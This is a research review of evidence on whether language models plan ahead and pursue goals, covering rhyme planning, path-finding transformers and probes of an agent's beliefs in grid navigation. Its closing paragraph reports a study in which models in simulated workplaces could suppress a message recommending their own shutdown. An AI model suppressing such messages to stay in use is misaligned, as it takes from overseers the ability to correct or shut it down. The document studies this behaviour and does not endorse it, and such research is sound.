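A network can store information that helps with later words without having chosen any of them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. With "breadcrumbs", information that helps with the next token also turns out to be useful later. For example, a model describing a storm may represent rain to predict the next word, and the same information may later help it predict "umbrella". Finding possible rhymes at a line break would be pre-caching, since the rhymes do little to help predict the first word of the new line.

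In ordinary training, an error on a later token also adjusts how the network processes earlier tokens, which can teach it to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments in what they call "myopic" training. A myopic network can still use its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later tokens. The table gives the average log loss (lower is better) for GPT-2, a small language model.

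| Version of GPT-2 | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 in ordinary training and by 1.93 in myopic training, so about 94 per cent of the benefit remained when the network had no incentive to prepare for later tokens. This favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports similar evidence from Gemma 2, where the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly helped predict the next one.

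Networks can learn to prepare for later outputs when a task requires it. Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of numbers in which some outputs depended on the sines of the previous ten numbers. With ordinary training, the network computed each sine when the number arrived and stored it for later. With myopic training, the network did only slightly better than one that always output zero. In language models, the benefit of pre-caching also increased with model size, up to the largest model they tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

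Few words in ordinary text need preparation, so an average over such text is weak evidence about couplets. How far ahead a network prepares also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks that generated strings from grammatical rules mostly encoded the next few tokens, while networks that found paths through graphs encoded tokens further ahead.

### Predicting a response from its prompt

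Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, argue that language models plan many features of a response before they begin to write it. They trained small probes on the activations for the prompt to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
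- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes did better than chance on all six in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they usually still worked on prompts from a different dataset. They also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

However, a response can be predictable without a plan. The prompt largely determines the response, especially when the model always writes its most probable token, as it did here. If the activations show that a maths problem is hard, a probe can predict a long solution even if the model works out each step only when it gets there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the information their probes found influences the response.

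Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether the information a probe read at a prompt's last token determined which animal appeared in a story. They copied the activations at that token into another prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model switched to the first prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually kept its original one. The information the probe read therefore rarely determined the animal, though the models may have planned it using information stored at other tokens. The words before the animal also showed little sign of planning. In one story, the model introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

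### How far ahead models plan a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word, which they call forward planning, and earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

A simple test of planning requires a model to plan only one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". In a study of five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article.

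The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. When the researchers steered activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one generated under steering, and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words in the line generated under steering had not made that rhyme any more likely.

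By contrast, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of planning universal. The researchers steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering it towards words that rhyme with "light" produced "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To see whether the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and the steered lines led to their new rhymes about as reliably.

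The two results are easier to reconcile if models often prepare for a rhyme only a few words in advance. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme information mattered mostly near the end of the line. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen likewise found features that seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues would count such a line as planned, even if the model had no ending prepared when it began the line.

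Where researchers intervene also matters. Steering the activations at the last word of the first line is much like changing that word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme whether or not the model plans. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore compares patching at the last word with patching at the line break. The table shows how often the second line took its rhyme from the prompt that supplied the patched activations.

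| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information at that position. The others still used the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by the small sample. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the information may specify a sound to match rather than a particular word, so the study of Claude is still the clearest evidence that a model selected a specific word before starting the next line.

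### Learning to find a path

Path-finding puzzles, unlike planning a rhyme, require a model to work through a series of steps, and researchers can control exactly how many. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), by Brinkmann and colleagues, studied a small transformer trained on 150,000 randomly generated trees. For each tree, the network received a shuffled list of connections, a starting point at the top and a goal, and had to write the path from start to goal. It was right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

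The network works backwards from the goal. In the tree below, suppose that it has to get from A to F.

```
        A
      /   \
     B     C
    / \   / \
   D   E F   G
```

To find a path from A to F in a tree, the network works backwards from F. It finds that F comes from C and that C comes from A, so the first step must be to C. When the path is too long to trace in the available layers, the network also works backwards from other points in the tree and joins the pieces. The network has look-ahead, since its first step depends on later ones. It doesn't need to search, because each point in a tree has only one parent, so there is only one path back to the start.

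In more general graphs, several routes may lead to or from the same point. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that small transformers could learn to search these graphs if they had the right training data. For each point, the network finds the set of points reachable from it, and it expands all these sets in parallel at each layer. For example, if it has found everything within two steps of each point, combining these sets gives everything within four. However, the networks struggled more to learn the task on larger graphs, and neither adding weights nor letting them write out their steps fixed this.

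The choice of training data can determine whether a network learns a general method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points in a graph are connected if no shortest path is longer than 3^L steps, which is nine steps for two layers. The network learns the general method when trained on graphs within this limit, but training on graphs beyond it teaches a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. Restricting training to graphs within the limit also helped standard transformers.

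Next-token training can discourage look-ahead too. In a "path-star" graph, several arms lead out from a centre, and the network has to write the path to the end of one of them. Only the first step requires look-ahead, because after that the network can follow the arm it is on. During training, it is given the correct first step before predicting the second, so it can get nearly every token right without learning to choose an arm. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks with ordinary training did poorly on this puzzle. Networks that also learned to predict their own next internal state solved close to 100 per cent of the graphs, so transformers can learn the task.

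Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models may be slow to learn planning because, when a model trains on text, the text supplies each correct word even if the model fails to predict it. A model that fails to predict "an", for example, still sees it and can then predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own earlier outputs, so it may face more pressure to plan.

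### From a rhyme to a lasting goal

When Claude writes towards a planned rhyme, its behaviour is goal-directed on a small scale. It represents the rhyme word in advance, and this representation shapes the words leading up to it. When researchers replace the represented word with another, the model writes words that lead to the new one. But the planned word is only one line away, and the model rhymes because the prompt asks for a couplet. The "rabbit" features represent the word itself, not a further aim that the word would serve.

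A model could also pursue a goal throughout a long task without planning far ahead. The trading agents that Arike and colleagues studied had their goal in the system prompt, so they could refer back to it before every trade. Evidence that a model plans only a few words ahead therefore doesn't show that it lacks longer-lasting goals.

A lasting goal should survive disturbances. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on a small scale by giving models the wrong article, such as "a" before "accountant". The best models still wrote the intended word 30 to 40 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of persistence, because the description of the job makes "accountant" likely whether or not the model had planned it. Stronger evidence would come from blocking one way of reaching an outcome and finding that the same internal representation led the model to another, over many steps of a task.

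A hidden goal would be harder to trace than a rhyme, because it might affect many decisions without determining any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing which features led to it. To do this, researchers must find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, and few have tried. The Qwen-3 models showed little complex planning, but they are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and planning increased with size among the models tested.

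## Testing behaviour and activations in the same language model agent

An agent may fail to reach its goal because it lacks the ability, which the GD measure allows for, or because it has false beliefs about its surroundings. Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour alone reveals little about an agent whose beliefs are unknown. Arghal and colleagues therefore tested a language model agent's behaviour and also estimated its beliefs from its activations.

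The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It moved through square grids drawn in text, with one symbol per cell, and was prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It saw the whole grid before every move, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. Arghal and colleagues had first tried hiding part of the grid, but under those conditions GPT-OSS-20B and even the stronger GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends.

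### Comparing moves with the shortest path

The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. Wall density ranged from 0, an open room, to 1, a maze with no loops. The agent attempted each grid ten times, and a move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

The agent's moves were correct 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. They were always correct in open rooms, but correct 66.6 per cent of the time in mazes. We would expect this from an agent that seeks the goal with limited ability, but a simple rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would also work perfectly in open rooms and often fail in mazes.

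Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes don't alter the length of the shortest path, and none of them significantly affected the agent's performance. The agent therefore probably wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right, as Langosco and colleagues' coin agent may have done. The tests don't exclude the simple rule, which works equally well on a rotated grid.

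### A key with nothing to open

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75 per cent of them were towards the key.

Each grid in a third set had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in identical grids without a key.

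Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt may have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening one. The agent may have misapplied this instruction. Researchers could check this by leaving keys out of the instructions. The 75 per cent figure should also be compared with a baseline, since up to half of random moves on an open grid would bring the agent closer to the key.

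### Reading a map from the activations

To find out how the agent represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produces a map.

On their conference poster, Arghal and colleagues report that a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified 69 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. A linear probe classified only 20 to 39 per cent correctly. They conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the design of the linear probe could also explain the gap. Because the coordinates were part of its input, the linear probe could only divide each grid into a few blocks with straight edges, one for each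 kind of square. It couldn't represent scattered walls even if the activations contained a perfect linear map. A fairer comparison would train a separate linear probe for each square. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes earlier work that found linear representations of the layout in transformers trained on mazes, though a general-purpose model may store it differently.

The decoded maps were blurred. On 11 × 11 grids, the probe labelled the agent's true square "agent" 85 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent of the squares with that label were correct, which implies that it marked about four squares as the agent in a typical grid. The single most probable square for the agent or the goal was exactly right about 80 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 20 to 40 per cent on the largest. The average miss was still less than two squares.

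Some of the blur may come from the probe's training data. Each grid has only one agent and one goal, so examples of these squares were repeated until every kind of square was equally common. This encourages a probe to predict the rare labels too often.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent, and the probe identified the agent's true square only 55 per cent of the time. The activations still held some information relevant to the goal, since a probe for the distance to the goal had a slightly smaller average error after reasoning than before.

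### Wrong on the real grid, correct on the decoded map

A blurred map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. In the drawing below, A is the agent, G is the goal and # is a wall. The decoded map places the goal one square too high.

```
  Real grid              Decoded map

  #  #  #  #  #  #       #  #  #  #  #  #
  #  .  .  .  .  #       #  .  .  .  G  #
  #  A  .  .  G  #       #  A  .  .  .  #
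  #  #  #  #  #  #       #  #  #  #  #  #
```

Suppose the agent moves up. This is a mistake on the real grid, because the agent is now four steps from the goal instead of three, but it is correct on the decoded map, where going up and then right is one of the shortest routes. An observer who saw only the real grid might doubt that the agent was seeking the goal. If the observer also had the decoded map, they could conclude that the agent was seeking the goal in the wrong place.

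Arghal and colleagues define the "recovery" rate as the share of wrong moves that would be correct if the decoded map were accurate. It averaged 57.9 per cent across grid sizes, and they conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The rate was highest where the agent made few mistakes. It was 88.4 per cent at a density of 0.2, where 5.5 per cent of moves were wrong, and 37.4 per cent in mazes, where a third of moves were wrong.

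These rates need a chance baseline, which the paper doesn't give. In the drawing, three moves are wrong on the real grid (up, down and left), and one of them is correct on the decoded map. An agent that made its mistakes at random would therefore have a recovery rate of 33 per cent here, even if it never used the map.

If the agent is acting on the decoded map, that map should also predict its moves better than the real grid does. But on average, 82.5 per cent of moves were correct on the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. Combining the published rates gives an approximate breakdown of every 100 moves.

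| The move was correct on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 89 | 66 |
| The real grid only | 9 | 13 |
| The decoded map only | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 8 |

When the map and the real grid disagree about a move, the real grid explains far more of the agent's moves on small grids, but the two explain about the same number on large ones. The recovery rate therefore shows that errors in the map could account for many of the agent's mistakes, but it is weak evidence that those errors caused the mistakes.

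Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map does worse because choosing one square each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty, so they tried keeping the 3, 5 or 10 most probable squares for each. The decoded maps then explained more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates makes more moves count as correct, whatever the agent believes. If the goal in the decoded map could be above, below or to the right of the agent, three of the four moves would suit at least one candidate. It would be useful to compare the decoded squares with the same number of squares chosen at random near the true positions. If the decoded squares explained more moves, that would be evidence that the map reflects something about the agent's beliefs.

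### Predicting the next ten moves

The researchers also trained a small transformer, which they call a decoder, to predict the agent's next ten moves from activations at the start of a run. The decoder predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses.

The best decoder, with two layers, predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from those after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. Decoding them gave the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which reasoning makes the activations more informative about the next move but less informative about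 the longer route.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for long sequences. Routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that had information about only the first move could beat random guessing by predicting that move five times. The evidence that the activations contain information about the next move is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they contain a plan.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model that decides whether to intervene. Information about the kind of intervention needed was strongest before the model began reasoning and gradually weakened, while a probe could read the final decision much more reliably at the end.

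A decoder might also work out a route itself from information about the grid. To check this, Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoder were doing the navigation, a larger one should do better, but the four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones. Even the one-layer decoder predicted the first move about half the time from activations recorded after the agent had reasoned, which suggests that the next move is easy to read from them. The control is less convincing for longer routes, because 3,000 training examples may have been too few for the largest decoder to learn to navigate.

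*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses a more direct control to study language models playing strategy games. It trains linear probes on a model's activations and the same kind of probe on the raw information in the prompt. The prompt probe was nearly as good as the activation probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. It was close to chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model must have computed some of what the activation probe decoded about these. Arghal and colleagues could add a similar control by training their decoder on the text of the grid.

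### Changing the activations

Even if the model computes the map itself, it may not use the map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues tested this by patching. They paired 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was correct in both, and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other.

Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did, but according to the paper's main text, only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. These do not include the tokens before reasoning, which supplied the map, although an appendix describes patching all layers as always effective. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same all 144 times.

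Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so its success provides little evidence about the decoded map. Researchers showed that the Sokoban network's plans affect its moves by editing them, but it remains unproven that the map affects this agent's moves. The failed patches don't rule out such an effect, because the relevant information may be spread over several layers.

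Other studies of language models have had more success. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that a linear probe could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering activations along the decision's direction reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the task. The decision to call a tool may be easier to steer than a map because a map contains many separate facts.

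*Goal Encoding in LLMs* gives stronger evidence that a goal drives behaviour. A model had to write code for a list of subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. The researchers identified attention heads whose output described the next subtask before the model began that subtask. They gave 250 of these heads the task description from another prompt, while the other heads still received the original. The model switched to the other prompt's subtask about 94 per cent of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

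The same paper may help explain why the narrow patches failed. Blocking 122 of the heads from reading the task had little effect, because others could take over, but blocking 250 sharply reduced performance. The model also seemed to keep rereading the task description instead of carrying the goal forward from token to token. If GPT-OSS-20B rereads its grid in the same way, it doesn't need to keep a detailed map at the tokens that Arghal and colleagues probed. The fading of the map after reasoning would then be weak evidence of how well the agent knows the grid.

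### Mistakes despite correct beliefs

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B again, in a fixed 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. Several of the researchers had also worked on the first study. The decoded map again became less accurate after the model reasoned, and the probe's accuracy at finding the agent's exact square fell from 34.8 per cent to 13.1 per cent.

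They dealt with uncertainty by weighting every possible state by its decoded probability, which avoids choosing a number of candidate squares. They also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the agent valued each state. The "belief–action gap" is the expected value the agent gives up by not making the best move under its decoded beliefs:

gap = max over a of E[ V(s, a) ] − E[ V(s, a_taken) ]

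Here V(s, a) is the estimated value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and the expectation is over the decoded state probabilities. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The agent's moves therefore fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer.

However, uncertainty in the probe's estimate can reduce the gap by itself. Suppose the goal is in the middle of a corridor, and a move is worth 1 if it leads towards the goal and 0 if it leads away. If the probe gives a 70 per cent probability that the agent is left of the goal, moving left produces a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probe gives 50 per cent, the gap is zero whichever way the agent moves. The estimated values were also rough. In held-out states, they predicted only 45.2 per cent of the agent's moves after reasoning.

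Okcu and colleagues also asked the model questions about the grid. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. A wrong map can't easily explain these mistakes, though the model answered in a separate run and may not have used the same information when it chose its move. In 15 other states, the model always answered correctly whether each neighbouring square was a wall, while probes were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. The decoded map therefore misses some of what the model can work out about its surroundings.

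Corrected beliefs rarely explained changes of mind either. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and forced an answer to track which move it preferred. The preference changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether the model correctly answered any of six questions about the grid.

Changing the model's written reasoning influenced its moves much more than steering its activations did. When the researchers gave the model a prompt followed by the start of its reasoning from a different decision, it gave the move that belonged to the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Steering activations towards a chosen move worked 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than steering in a random direction. The transplanted reasoning may have carried a false belief about the agent's position as well as a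 preference for a move. For an agent that reasons in writing, probing a few tokens may therefore be a poor way to find the beliefs that guide its actions.

### When beliefs are better than actions

Sobotka and colleagues found a larger gap between information and action in repeated two-player games. They decoded estimates of the opponent's strategy from three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and calculated the best reply to each estimate. These replies would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95 per cent of games.

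This is almost the opposite of the explanation that Arghal and colleagues favour, in which the agent acts sensibly on a poor map. Both could be true, since games and grids are different tasks. But a simple probe could estimate the opponent's strategy almost as well from the prompt as from the activations. The result therefore shows that the models had enough information to play better, but it is weaker evidence that they had formed a belief from that information and then ignored it. The same pattern held when the models stated their estimates in words, which supports Sobotka and colleagues' view that part of the problem lies in turning beliefs into actions.

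Not knowing what models believe also limits large behavioural studies. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each scenario gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the model down. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether the model had been given a goal and whether misbehaving would achieve anything.

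The last of these resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent. A model that suppresses a message to stay in use should do so less often when suppressing it would make no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues found only small effects, which they count as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But they did not know whether the models had noticed that their actions would be ineffective, and the relevant details were often less prominent than those about threats or conflicting goals. A model that missed these details would behave the same way whether or not it cared about the outcome. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking the models what they expected to happen, or probing for it, if they could also show that the models used those expectations when they acted.
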